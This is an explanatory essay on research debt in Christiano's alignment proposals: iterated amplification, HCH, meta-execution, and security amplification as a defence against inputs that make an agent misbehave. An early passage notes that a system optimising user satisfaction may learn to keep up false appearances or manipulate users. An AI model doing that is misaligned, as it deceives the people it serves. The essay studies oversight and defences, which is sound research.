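# Research debt and unclear concepts in early AI alignment proposals

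## Research debt and the early amplification proposals

Iterated amplification is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their users want. It aims to train AI systems to do work that people cannot check for themselves. Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, described the proposal in blog posts from 2016 onwards, along with related ideas such as HCH, meta-execution and security amplification. The posts puzzled many serious readers. In August 2020, Chi Nguyen wrote in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* that people outside the project were often confused about it, and that no account of it was both complete and easy to understand.

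Researchers later tested some of these ideas and dropped others. They may have chosen on the merits, but they may also have passed over some ideas because they were too hard to learn.

### The supervision problem

Machine learning needs a training signal, a way of scoring a system's attempts so that it can improve. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge whether a car is driving well. But some tasks are "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, setting economic policy or securing a large network of computers. One person can't do these jobs or take in enough of the situation to judge someone else's attempt. Outcomes, such as economic growth over several years, would eventually provide a signal,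 but too slowly to learn much from.

In practice, developers fall back on a proxy, something measurable that tends to correlate with what they want. Christiano and his co-authors give the example of user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system that maximises satisfaction ratings may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into rating it highly.

Ajeya Cotra's summary of the proposal, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, presents this as a trade-off. Developers can train a system to imitate a person, which reduces the danger but limits the system to roughly what people can do. Or they can reward it for results, which lets it find strategies no person would have thought of. But the reward is only a proxy for what they want, and optimising even an almost correct proxy could end in disaster. The problem is how to build a system far more capable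 than the best humans when developers only know how to align systems that copy humans.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical version of the difficulty in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They describe what people want as a function $f$ from situations to correct actions, which is hard for people to compute and easy for an AI. They study debate, a rival of amplification in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge, and ask how many mistakes the systems make while learning $f$ from the judge's verdicts. For every constant $d > 1$, they construct cases where the best deterministic learner makes at most $d$ mistakes if the judge is always right, but where $k$ wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to $d \times k$. In ordinary online learning, $k$ wrong labels lead to only about $k$ mistakes, plus smaller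 terms. These are worst-case results about debate, so they don't carry over directly to amplification, but they make it risky to assume that a supervisor who is nearly always right is good enough.

Overseeing AI work has also become a pressing practical problem. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report that AI writes 75% or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers well before the output becomes too difficult for experts to follow. "Scalable oversight" is the general name for methods that extend limited human supervision to stronger systems, and they know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using it in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes debate and extra computing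 power for the weaker overseer among the options, with a warning that they might not scale to superhuman systems. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano himself thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

### Amplify, distil, repeat

Cotra's example is a personal assistant. A person, H, trains a model to read instructions, write emails, and arrange meetings as she would. The model has no skills that H lacks, but it is fast and she can run many copies of it.

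*Amplification* comes next. H takes on a harder version of the job with the copies to help her. One copy finds a time for the client's recurring team meetings, another sorts out lunch, another balances the client's budget, and H puts the answers together. The group makes better decisions than H alone, at a much higher cost in time and computing. *Distillation* then brings the cost down: H's team trains a new, fast model to reproduce what the whole slow group does. H starts again with copies of the new model as her helpers, and so on. In symbols, with $A_t$ for the model after round $t$:

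$$A_{t+1} = \text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}(H, A_t))$$

H is the same person in every round, and only the helpers change. A commenter under Cotra's post calculated how fast the imagined team grows. If each group consists of one person and two copies of the latest model, and the starting model contributes nothing, then after $n$ rounds the model is imitating a group of $2^n - 1$ people, or 1,023 people after ten rounds.

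AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned in a similar way. A slow search through possible moves improved on the network's first guesses, the network learned to predict the result of the search, and the cycle repeated. Go's rules determine who wins, but Christiano and colleagues point out that amplification has no outside measure of a good answer, and that the goal is implicit in how the person picks subquestions and combines the replies. The method might therefore work on tasks nobody can score, but the next model would also learn any fault in how the person combines the replies.

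Cotra names three conditions that probably have to hold. Distillation must not introduce aims that the group didn't have. Combining well-behaved copies must produce a well-behaved group. At least some people must be able to solve arbitrarily hard problems by delegation, given unlimited time, memory, and helpers about as clever as themselves. All three were open questions when Cotra wrote.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised process in which a person answers questions by consulting perfect imitations of themselves, who can each do the same. Meta-execution splits a question among many copies of an agent so that each copy sees only small pieces of it. Security amplification aims to combine copies of an agent so that it is harder to find inputs that make the group misbehave than inputs that make one copy misbehave.

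Christiano published the HCH post on his blog on 29 January 2016 and the security amplification post on 26 October of that year. The first machine-learning paper on iterated amplification came out in October 2018. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) announced it on 22 October and described the idea as "in its very early stages". The paper's experiments covered five toy problems, with a hand-written program standing in for the person. In November 2018 the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field, began to repost the older essays as a series. The HCH repost, Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), is dated 25 November, and the posts on security amplification and meta-execution were scheduled for February 2019. So a newcomer who followed the series was reading an essay almost three years old as current work.

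### Research debt

While Christiano was writing these posts, two machine-learning researchers gave a name to the trouble that many of his readers would have. Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, start from technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now and cost more later. Research, they argue, builds up a debt of the same sort in four forms:

- *Poor exposition*: no good explanation of an important idea exists, and each reader has to struggle through alone.
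- *Undigested ideas*: the idea is still in its first rough form, without the analogies and ways of thinking that would make it easy.
- *Bad abstractions and notation*: a field gets stuck with whatever formalism came first. Physicists, for instance, call an object with extra electrons negative.
- *Noise*: so many papers compete for attention that nobody can filter them.

Their common element is interpretive labour, the effort of getting an idea from one person to another. A writer can do most of it or leave most of it to the audience. If explaining takes effort $a$ and each of $N$ readers spends effort $b$ on understanding, the total is roughly $a + bN$. The writer explains the idea only once, but the readers' total effort grows with every new reader. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 28 hours in total.

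The argument depends on the number of readers, $N$. Saving a second for each of fifty specialists saves less than a minute in total, so an author with fifty readers can reasonably spend the afternoon on a new idea instead of a clearer explanation. But if each of the fifty loses ten hours, the total is 500 hours, and it keeps growing as students arrive. Olah and Carter measured none of this. Their essay draws on their own experience of research, and it is better as a description of how the burden is distributed than as evidence of how large it is.

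Olah and Carter think good researchers often leave their work poorly explained mainly because most of them have more to gain from pursuing new results, and less because they like their work to look difficult. Those who would like to explain find no career path and few role models, and their colleagues don't count explaining as a real contribution. The journal that published the essay, *Distill*, tried to change this by giving explanations the standing of scientific papers. In *Distill Hiatus*, which Olah helped to draft, Distill (2021) suspended publication and gave up the theory behind the journal. Institutions open to unconventional work had taken it seriously wherever it appeared, and the others had not changed their view. The editors had come to see the effort of producing good explanations as the main obstacle. They had often spent 50 or more hours improving a single early submission,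 and several volunteers burned out. A good account of Christiano's posts would likewise have taken a lot of effort, even in a field that rewarded the work.

Olah and Carter also concede that it is "extremely natural" for a young idea to go through a stage of debt, like an engineer's early prototype, and any criticism of the early posts has to take this into account. The damage comes when people stop at that stage. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which covers research that people do together with AI, adds that unresolved work becomes debt only once a later claim or decision depends on it. By that test, Christiano's posts took on debt early, since the post on meta-execution uses a variant of HCH, and a reader who doesn't understand HCH won't understand meta-execution either.

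This kind of debt can build up even when every result is correct. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) describes libraries of machine-checked proofs that grow faster than anyone can read them, and includes a forecast that, for such libraries, readable accounts will matter more than verification.

Olah and Carter call the work of reducing research debt "distillation", and alignment researchers adopted the term. It can be confusing alongside Christiano's work, where distillation is a training step. "Explainer" is a less ambiguous name for a text that makes existing ideas easier to learn.

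### Three causes of difficulty

A reader who calls a post unclear may have run into any of three problems, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes an idea is fully worked out but badly explained. In a small example from Cotra's summary, the first assistant is already almost as capable as the person who trained it. In the 2018 paper, the model begins by answering at random, learns the simple answers the person can give unaided, and improves from there. According to a reader's comment, Christiano had agreed elsewhere that the wording was misleading and said he would probably correct it, but neither published version had changed. A better account already existed, and a careful editor could have inserted it in minutes.

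Sometimes the idea itself is unfinished, and an explainer can clearly mark the gaps but needs research to fill them. Cotra calls the scheme a template with "slots" for amplification and distillation procedures that nobody had fully specified. Christiano's preface to the 2018 series described a research program rather than a worked-out solution. Years later, answering a reader's question in *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, he wrote that the algorithm was "still not really fleshed out" and that each existing version was unsatisfactory in some way.

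Some ideas are hard to understand however they are worded. HCH takes two or three sentences to define, and Christiano thought it easy to specify very precisely, but the definition is recursive. An earlier wording of *Humans Consulting HCH* introduces the recursion with the phrase "to make things twice as tricky", and the later one names the person Hugh, which helps a little. Nobody has found a wording that removes the recursion, because it is essential to the idea.

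In practice, unavoidable difficulty is hard to tell apart from unfinished work. A commenter on the HCH post asked whether the definition might have many solutions, some of them weird. If so, part of what looked like unavoidable difficulty was unfinished work. In his introduction to the forum series *Iterated Amplification*, Christiano told readers that four of the posts describe variants of one idea from different perspectives, and advised them to concentrate on whichever they found clearest. Offering several descriptions can be a good way to teach a hard subject, or a sign that the writer hasn't yet found the best form for the idea. Olah and Carter add that individual researchers often hold a much more developed version of an idea than the public one. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a finished idea that its author never wrote up from an unfinished one.

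The term "research debt" covers both poorly explained ideas and ideas with a central part missing, so applying it to an idea doesn't show whether the idea deserved more attention than it got. The field lost something if a sound idea disappeared because the only account of it was poor. But if researchers didn't pursue an idea because a central part was missing, they may have judged it correctly, whatever they thought of the writing.

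Several kinds of evidence help to tell the cases apart. The posts themselves show whether a definition is complete, but not how hard readers will find it. Attempts to formalise an idea are a good test of whether it was finished. Learners' accounts record where people got stuck, but omit those who gave up quietly. The disputes between Christiano and his critics show whether an objection goes away once he has explained what he meant. If it doesn't, the wording wasn't the problem. Experiments show which ideas were definite enough to implement and how simplified versions performed. The publication record shows when people stopped mentioning an idea, but seldom why. Studies of jargon in other fields can at best suggest how many readers difficult writing drives away.

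## How the posts define HCH and meta-execution

In Christiano's description of HCH, a person named Hugh consults perfect copies of himself in the form of a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to consult.

Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on splitting hard tasks among many people, gives a small example of what the copies are for in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. A worker has fifteen minutes to find 351 × 5,019. She asks one copy of herself for 300 × 5,019 and another for 50 × 5,019, and gets 1,505,700 and 250,950. A third copy adds those two numbers to the remaining 5,019, and she replies with 1,761,669. Each of the four did only easy work, and any of the copies could have split its own question again.

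Christiano meant HCH for larger questions than multiplication. He offered it as the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly what a person would conclude with far more time and help than anyone has, though he said it had plenty of problems. In an earlier version of the idea, he defined his "considered judgment" about a question as whatever he would say after working on it for a few days with all the usual tools, plus an oracle that could immediately tell him his considered judgment about any other question.

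### A circular definition and a sequence

Write $h(Q, M)$ for the answer Hugh gives to question $Q$ when he can consult machine $M$. HCH is then a machine that satisfies

$$M(Q) = h(Q, M)$$

for every question. $M$ appears on both sides, so this is a condition on the machine and not yet a recipe for building it. For the multiplication problem the condition is enough, because the questions get smaller until someone can answer them unaided. But suppose Hugh passes a question on to the machine unchanged and repeats whatever comes back. The condition becomes $M(Q) = M(Q)$, and any answer at all satisfies it. Or suppose Hugh is contrary, puts a yes/no question to the machine and then says the opposite. Now no answer satisfies it.

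Christiano accepted the first of these problems when a commenter raised it. He replied that if the chains of questions never end, "HCH isn't uniquely defined even once you specify H", and that excluding bad solutions takes some work. His statement in the post that HCH is easy to specify very precisely therefore holds only if Hugh breaks questions down in a way that eventually stops, a condition the post doesn't include.

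There is also a way to build HCH from the bottom up. No real computer has perfect copies of Hugh, but it might have a prediction algorithm $P$ that learns to imitate him. Christiano writes $\text{HCH}^P$ for $P$'s prediction of what a person would say after consulting $\text{HCH}^P$. In a comment under Christiano's post, Rafael Harth unrolls this into a sequence. With the person's part written out in full, it runs:

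- $P_0$ is $P$'s imitation of Hugh working alone.
- $P_1$ is $P$'s imitation of Hugh when he can consult $P_0$.
- $P_n$ is $P$'s imitation of Hugh when he can consult $P_{n-1}$.

$\text{HCH}^P$ is the limit of $P_n$ as $n$ grows. Harth's own wording is shorter and has each stage predict the output of the stage before. Read literally, this drops Hugh after the first step and produces only copies of copies. But the improvement comes from Hugh, who uses the previous imitation to do something it couldn't do alone. Each stage needs its own round of training, so nobody could reach the limit.

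This is the same loop as in iterated amplification, where $P_n$ is the model after round $n$. The loop would approach HCH if every imitation were perfect.

With perfect imitation, we can easily check whether the sequence settles. If Hugh's questions go $d$ levels deep before someone can answer unaided, $P_d$ gives the final answer and every later stage repeats it. If Hugh just passes the question on, every stage returns the answer he would have given alone, so the sequence settles on one of the many solutions, though not a very useful one. With the contrary Hugh, the sequence alternates between yes and no and has no limit.

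Christiano describes two other buildable versions. In one, a reinforcement learner (a program that learns by trial and reward) tries to get the best evaluation from a person who can consult that same learner. In the other, a prediction market forecasts what a person would say after consulting the market. He points out that none of these systems can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. He guessed that only the reinforcement learning version would probably match the capability of what it was built from, and he was unsure whether any of the systems would keep to the person's judgement. A guarded Hugh, who refuses to act on advice he can't understand, makes the system safer but less capable.

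Christiano was more optimistic about how large a problem a finite tree of people could handle. A commenter proposed ten levels, with one day of thinking and ten questions for each person. That comes to 1,111,111,111 days of work, or about three million years. Christiano put this "in the ballpark" of starting with no calculus and arriving at general relativity, and he acknowledged that most people were less hopeful. His estimate depended on letting the people pass pointers to each other, which the definition of HCH in his post doesn't include.

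### Weak and strong HCH

In the original version, now called weak HCH, Hugh sends a question to a copy of himself, gets one answer, and has no further contact with that copy. The question has to contain everything the copy needs. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million items, where the first worker couldn't read the list or write it out for helpers.

Christiano dealt with this in two posts. One introduced *annotated functional programming*, in which a message can contain pointers that stand for pieces of data without showing them. If the first worker marks the two numbers in "What is 300 × 5,019?" as separate pieces, the next worker sees only "What is #1 × #2?" She can open either pointer or pass it on unopened. A worker who has to summarise a book gets the first sentence and a pointer to the rest.

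The other post introduced *strong HCH*, in which helpers remain available after they reply. In Ought's example, a worker asks a helper for the size of a football field and then asks the same helper, "What about a soccer field?" The helper needs to remember the first question to understand the second. Messages can also contain pointers to helpers, so a worker can ask one helper to have two others debate a question and report their arguments.

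Ought points out that recursion and pointers together are enough to carry out any calculation that a computer can. For instance, each worker could perform a single step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. This result is about the arrangement of workers and leaves open whether real people could find a useful way to divide up a hard problem.

Strong HCH also requires that a worker be able to return to an earlier version of a helper and ask a different follow-up question, as if the first had never been asked. A program can do this easily by saving a copy of an agent and restarting it, but people can't be restored to an earlier state. For human workers, Ought suggests giving the helper's notes to a different person each time and accepting the loss of anything the helper remembered but didn't write down.

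### Three readings of HCH

People who agree on the definition of HCH can still be discussing different things. In *Epistemology of HCH*, Adam Shimi distinguishes three readings, each with its own questions and standard of success.

HCH can be read as an account of enlightened judgement. Nobody has observed such a judgement, so Shimi suggests testing the account against intuitions, much as scientists test a theory against data. For example, an enlightened judgement should draw on several perspectives and shouldn't change unless new information comes in. On this reading, HCH succeeds if it is simple and fits the intuitions that matter most for getting an AI system to answer questions as its user would want.

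HCH can also be a scheme that might be safe if someone built it. Shimi contrasts this with coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that defines what people truly want as what they would want if they had all the facts, time to consider every option, and enough self-knowledge to catch their own biases. That definition sets a target without explaining how to build anything that meets it. HCH has a structure that engineers can try to approximate, and they can ask how close a real system would get and whether it would cost too much to compete with less careful ones.

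HCH can also be treated as a model of computation. Nobody can define a reasonable person mathematically, so a theorist replaces Hugh with a program, or with an oracle that has stated properties. The theorist can then prove which problems the tree can solve and what resources it needs.

An objection that is serious on one reading of HCH may be irrelevant on another. Joe Collman argued that a judge who cares about the world will often reward an important answer over a relevant one. Shimi applies this to HCH, where an altruistic Hugh might answer a trivial question with the cure for a cancer. This is a problem for HCH as an account of enlightened judgement, because such a judgement should at least address the question. It doesn't affect a theorem about which problems the tree can solve, because the theorist assumes a worker who does as asked.

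Conversely, if experiments showed that people who each see one small piece of a problem can't solve much together, this would count heavily against HCH as a scheme to build. Shimi places Ought's experiments under that reading. But HCH might still describe the judgement we would like to have, just as a perfectly efficient engine is a useful ideal for engineers who will never build one. Abram Demski's work on HCH belongs to the third reading. He recasts HCH as a kind of randomised oracle machine designed to answer questions about itself without running into contradictions like the contrary Hugh's. The human plays almost no part in this version, so a reader who expects a theory of good judgement will find it baffling.

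The readings aren't completely independent, though, because anyone who studies how to approximate HCH assumes that it is worth approximating. If Collman's objection is right, even an efficient and accurate approximation would answer the wrong questions. The experiments would still be correct about what such a system can do.

### Meta-execution, step by step

Meta-execution starts from an agent, A, that competently pursues some set of values. Christiano wanted to combine many copies of A into a more powerful and more robust agent, Meta(A), with the same values. Each copy only has to work out what should happen next in its own small part of the problem.

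The copies work on messages. A message is a piece of text that may contain pointers to other messages or to agents. Since the messages behind the pointers can contain pointers of their own, one short sentence can sit at the top of a tree of any size. A copy can read the few messages in front of it, but it sees a pointer only as a label, such as [red], until it decides to open it. It has four operations:

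- *Look*: open a pointer and read the message behind it.
- *Spawn*: create a new agent and get a pointer to it.
- *Ask*: send a message to an agent and see the reply.
- *Reply*: send an answer to whoever asked, and stop.

Nothing in the system ever changes. If a copy asks a helper to sort the list [purple], it gets back a new list, say [black], and [purple] stays as it was. Agents work the same way, so after a helper answers a question there are two helpers, one who remembers answering and one who has never heard the question. A copy with pointers to both can talk to either.

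Christiano chose this rule because it makes a good reply easy to describe. If agents could alter shared objects, each would need to know who else was relying on an object and what they expected of it, and those expectations would have to be built into the agent from the start. If objects can't change, an agent only has to work out which reply would be accurate and helpful. He thought there was little room to vary the scheme without making it much uglier.

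Ought gives the same argument for unchangeable objects, but notes that nobody can improve a worker's reply once it has been given, and a mistake can travel all the way up the tree. Ought also sketches an alternative in which every worker's notes stay open and later workers can correct them. This is harder to define than Christiano's version, because someone has to decide which notes need attention next and it is unclear how to divide up the computing budget.

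In his version, the first agent receives a budget of a fixed number of operations, such as a billion. It uses one each time it looks at something or sends a message. When it asks a helper a question, it also gives the helper part of its remaining budget, and the helper returns whatever it doesn't use. An agent with nothing left must reply immediately, even if only to report an error and request more operations. The budget also prevents the endless chains that cause trouble for HCH, because each copy that passes its question on unchanged uses up an operation.

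### The smallest of three numbers

Suppose the numbers 7, 2 and 5 lie behind the pointers [red], [green] and [blue], and the first agent reads the question "Which is the smallest of [red], [green] and [blue]?" It could reply after three lookups, one for each pointer. But it couldn't view a million numbers at once, so an example in which it delegates is more instructive.

| Step | Who acts | Operation | Cost |
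|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First agent | Spawn a helper, [H] | 0 |
| 2 | First agent | Ask [H]: "Which is smaller, [red] or [green]?" | 1 |
| 3 | Helper | Look at [red] and find 7 | 1 |
| 4 | Helper | Look at [green] and find 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Helper | Reply: "[green]" | 0 |
| 6 | First agent | Ask [H]: "Which is smaller, [green] or [blue]?" | 1 |
| 7 | Helper, with no memory of steps 2 to 5 | Look at [green] and find 2 | 1 |
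| 8 | Same helper | Look at [blue] and find 5 | 1 |
| 9 | Same helper | Reply: "[green]" | 0 |
| 10 | First agent | Reply: "[green]" | 0 |

That makes ten operations, six of which use budget. The first agent found the smallest number without seeing any of the numbers, and neither helper saw more than two. One spawn was enough for both comparisons because [H] still points to the helper as it was before the first question. For $n$ numbers, the same method takes $4n - 2$ operations and uses $3(n-1)$ units of budget, about three times as much as reading them directly.

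The zeros in the last column are partly guesswork. Christiano deducts from an agent's budget for looking and for sending a message. A reply must use no budget, since an agent with none left still has to reply, but he doesn't say how much spawning uses.

### The level of indirection

The tree in the example began with the question that someone wanted answered, but the first question in meta-execution is always what an agent in a certain state should do after it receives a certain input. Both the state and the input are behind pointers. The state is whatever the agent remembers, and the input here would be the request to find the smallest number. The first agent uses one more operation to open the input and then carries on as before, so the total rises from six operations to seven. Its reply now describes an action for Meta(A) to take, such as printing "2".

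Ought explain the purpose of the extra step. Write $M^H$ for any mechanism that solves problems by giving small tasks to a worker $H$. Now replace $H$ with a substitute, $X$. When a task reaches $X$, it doesn't do the task. It sends $M^H$ a new question: "What action should we take in context #1?" The result is

$$M^X = M^{M^H}$$

In meta-execution, a tree of workers chooses each action that a single worker would otherwise choose. These workers can view the original task in fragments. For example, they might see a word as the letter R and a pointer to the remaining letters. If they can choose an action without opening every fragment, they can reuse it in other cases where the fragments they opened are the same. Meta-execution is linked to security amplification because a message that would make a worker malfunction if he read it whole may be harmless in pieces.

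Christiano's code expresses meta-execution as `Meta(HCH(A, n))`, where $n$ is the budget. HCH appears in it once, while Ought's formula has $M$ twice, so the two look like different systems. They are consistent if Christiano's expression is Ought's $X$, the substitute worker, which Ought then used inside another mechanism. Readers had to work this out themselves. In *what does meta execution without indirection look like*, Donovan guessed that the version without indirection would begin with the specific question, and Ought's account supports this guess.

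Meta(A) also has to turn the final reply, which may be a tree of pointers, into an action. The system first asks what string of characters the agent should output, then what state the agent should end up in. The new state is a message, so it needs no further work. The system extracts the string one character at a time, as ASCII codes, the numbers computers use to store characters. To find each number, the system can ask whether it is zero and whether it is even or odd, then do the same with half of it.

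The character "2" has the code 50. Repeatedly halving 50 and rounding down gives 25, 12, 6, 3, 1 and 0. Along the way, the system asks seven times whether the number is zero and six times whether it is even or odd. Reading a one-digit answer therefore takes thirteen questions, more than the ten operations needed to find the answer. But each question calls for a plain yes or no, so the system can ask again if it gets any other reply.

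### The post as an explanation

Near the top of his post, Christiano defines meta-execution as "annotated functional programming + strong HCH + a level of indirection". The definition is concise, but it relies on the reader knowing all three terms. The first two had their own posts, but "level of indirection" did not. Programmers use that phrase for reaching one thing through another that stands in for it. Christiano describes the indirect first question and explains that the agent carries out a decision process instead of deciding directly, but he doesn't connect either of these to the phrase or explain what the indirection is for.

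A reader who wants to follow the whole post needs to know:

- what HCH is, and how strong HCH differs from it;
- how programs work when they never alter their data, a style that Christiano compares to the language Lisp and admits may seem "a little weird" to newcomers;
- that an "agent" here is anything that takes an observation and returns an action, with a state it carries forward;
- what capability amplification and security amplification are, because he proposes meta-execution as a way to do both;
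- enough Python to read a one-line function definition.

None of this is unusual for a software engineer who has read Christiano's earlier posts in order, and the outline of the four operations is clear without most of it. Christiano thought the outline would be enough for most purposes, and told readers that looking at the code was probably the easiest way to learn the details.

There are good reasons for that advice. A program can't run until its author has settled what every command does, including details that prose can leave out, such as the resources needed to spawn an agent. Christiano gives this reason in the notes to *alba*, his code for an early training scheme called ALBA, which he wrote "to be very concrete/precise about exactly how the proposed system would work". A reader can also start the program and take the place of one of the copies, typing commands and seeing only what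 a copy would see. The post linked to a demonstration, so readers could follow an example without installing anything.

The code and the post describe slightly different systems. The post has four operations, and the program has five commands. The program's `ask` command creates a helper and questions it in one step, so the example above would take nine commands instead of ten. A separate command handles follow-up questions. The `reflect` command, which gives an agent a pointer to itself, has no counterpart in the post, and Ought use the same name for a command that returns a record of the entire computation. According to Christiano's notes, the part of the program called `HCH` "roughly implements annotated functional programming", though his post lists annotated functional programming and strong HCH as separate ingredients. A newcomer who looks up HCH in the code will therefore find a third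 definition.

Christiano warned that ALBA had "deal-breaking problems" and definitely wouldn't produce an aligned system if used with powerful AI. Those problems concern the whole training scheme, so the code can still be a good description of meta-execution. A more basic limitation is that the code shows what happens when an agent asks a question, but not why the designer wanted the question to be indirect.

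Ought explained that purpose in a few paragraphs, with one short example of a sentence broken into letters, so Christiano could have explained the idea better than he did. Better wording won't supply the condition missing from HCH, though, because that condition still has to be worked out.

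## Security amplification and the attempts to make it precise

In his October 2016 post on security amplification, Christiano started with an agent, A, that behaves well on most inputs. A group built from copies of A could spend a day on work that A does in a second, and was supposed to be much harder to attack.

He wanted such a group because a trained system inherits its teacher's weaknesses. If some message would trick or frighten a person into giving a terrible answer, a faithful imitation of that person will give one too, and a strong optimiser that searches for whatever wins human approval may well find the message. Christiano hoped to remove such weaknesses through repeated rounds of security amplification and distillation. This would only deal with weaknesses that came from the human, so flaws that the training process introduced would need a different remedy.

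He measured security by how hard it is to find a bad input, and required each round to multiply that difficulty. Doubling the difficulty ten times makes an attack 1,024 times harder, while adding the original difficulty ten times makes it only eleven times harder. He admitted that difficulty isn't a single number and that "behaves badly" is imprecise. He also thought the method probably couldn't help an agent that often fails on random inputs.

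### Why voting isn't enough

Six days earlier, Christiano had written about *reliability amplification*, which deals with random failures. If a group's answer depends on ten copies, any of which can spoil it, and each copy goes wrong 1% of the time, the group fails nearly 10% of the time. He proposed that three copies discuss each decision, each suggest an action, and vote for the suggestions they approve of.

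If the copies fail independently, two or more of the three will be bad in about 0.03% of cases, and exactly one will be bad in about 2.9%. So if two good copies can always recognise a good proposal, the failure rate drops from 1% to 0.03%. If they can't, and the choice between proposals is random, it stays at 1%.

Engineers use the same method to protect computers from faults, but a calculation has one right answer that the working machines can agree on. Christiano gave the example of a decision with 99 good answers and one bad one. If each copy picks at random and the good copies can't agree, the bad answer keeps its 1% share. The copies also need a shared plan, so that the others can carry on if one fails halfway through. And a bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could sway the vote.

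Christiano worked out when the gains would exceed the costs. Say that a round of capability amplification adds $\Delta'$ to the group's capability and multiplies its failure rate by $R'$, while a round of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by $R$ and costs $\Delta$ in capability. With $n$ rounds of the one and $m$ of the other, capability rises if $n\Delta' > m\Delta$, and reliability rises if $m \log R > n \log R'$. Some mixture achieves both exactly when

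$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'} > \frac{\Delta}{\log R}.$$

He thought this plausible but far from certain. The condition is clear, but he proposed no unit for capability, so nobody could check whether a real system met it.

Voting among copies helps only when the copies fail independently. If an argument persuades one of ten copies to sabotage the group, it will persuade the other nine too, so they will all vote the same way.

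### Three imaginary attacks

Christiano tried security amplification on three hypothetical weaknesses. In the simplest, A fails badly whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, no copy of A has to read the whole phrase, because the first copy sees only a pointer to a list of characters and other copies handle one word each. Together they build the meaning from statements such as "[x] satisfies property [y]".

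Christiano then made the problem harder by supposing that A fails if it merely thinks of the phrase. A copy that has seen "not playing so" might guess the ending. The group can't deliberately avoid the phrase because it doesn't know which one is dangerous, but it can choose its own wording partly at random. An attacker would have to engineer a situation in which the group is likely to produce those exact words by itself. This protects only against unusual phrases, and if the trigger were a common one like "one more", Christiano would give up on A.

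His next case was an argument so persuasive that it convinces A of something false. Hiding individual words doesn't help, because someone eventually has to judge the argument. The group can still ask separately whether [x] follows from [a] and [b], and then review the list of steps. If one step was misleading, another round can break it into smaller ones, but the review might also be misleading.

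That possibility leads to the objection that could defeat the whole method. An argument might convince A, the record of A being convinced might also look sound to A, and so on at every level of review. Christiano called this a fixed point. If such an argument exists, an attack never becomes harder than finding it, however many rounds the group goes through. He couldn't think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that such an argument would be a flaw, since an argument that survives every check may be convincing for good reasons.

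The third weakness is a faulty intuition that A can't break down any further. For example, a person who considers a thought experiment about simulations and torture may panic and answer irrationally. Christiano suggested asking about many random variants, looking for reasons to distrust the reaction, and treating it as one piece of evidence among several. He again doubted that "vulnerability" was the right word for a bad answer that persists after these steps.

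In both of the harder cases, he ends by questioning whether the remaining failure is a failure at all. He may be right, but the argument needs a definition of bad behaviour that doesn't depend on what A would approve of after checking, and he had left that definition open. Without one, it is hard to see what would count as a counterexample.

Christiano warned readers that most of the post was "somewhat informal and rambling", and he considered it an open question whether meta-execution could work at all. He expected it to be hard to tell whether meta-execution made a system more secure, although in making this point he wrote "reduces security" in one sentence and "amplifies security" in his conclusion. In a note he added later, he wrote that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution "on its own can't work".

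### Putting a number on a question

In a later post, Christiano replaced the examples with the outline of a proof. He now considered agents that communicate by text, and defined an attack as a series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating. Suppose every question has a complexity. Let $k_A$ be the complexity of the simplest question that works as an attack on one agent, and $k_0$ the level at which questions become too simple to break down. If $k_A > k_0$, the group can keep dividing a dangerous question until all the pieces are too simple to do harm. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on one member, and a group made of such groups would be safer still.

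He listed five things the argument needs:

1. a procedure for breaking questions down;
2. a suitable measure of complexity;
3. a proof that every question above $k_0$ breaks into strictly simpler pieces;
4. a reason to think that questions below $k_0$ are safe;
5. a reason to think that a group of corrigible agents is itself corrigible, meaning honest and cooperative towards the user and helpful in finding and correcting mistakes.

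Meta-execution was his candidate for the procedure. For the measure, he imagined someone asking him to produce a question at random. He might type random characters, or think of something in his own life, or use any other method that wasn't actively malicious. Let $\mu(Q)$ be the probability that he comes up with question $Q$. Then

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q).$$

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits. A question that he would produce once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of ten bits.

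One of his methods matters more than the rest. Half of the time, he generates a random question, imagines the group answering it, and picks one of the subquestions that come up. Suppose each question has $N$ subquestions, and that $Q'$ is a subquestion of the parents $Q_1, Q_2, \ldots$. He produces $Q'$ in this way if he uses the method (probability ½), starts from one of its parents, and then picks $Q'$ out of $N$ subquestions. So

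$$\mu(Q') \geq \frac{1}{2N} \sum_i \mu(Q_i).$$

A subquestion $Q'$ is simpler than its parent $Q$ if $\mu(Q') > \mu(Q)$. The inequality guarantees this whenever $Q$ has less than $1/(2N)$ of the parents' total probability. With $N = 16$, the threshold is $1/32 = 2^{-5}$. For the guarantee to hold, a split must discard enough information that someone who saw only the subquestion would need more than five further bits to identify the parent.

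Christiano's example is "when did [a] happen?", which could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. Two equally likely parents give only one bit. To meet the condition with $N = 16$, the subquestion needs more than 32 equally likely parents, and a question about the date of an unnamed event probably has far more.

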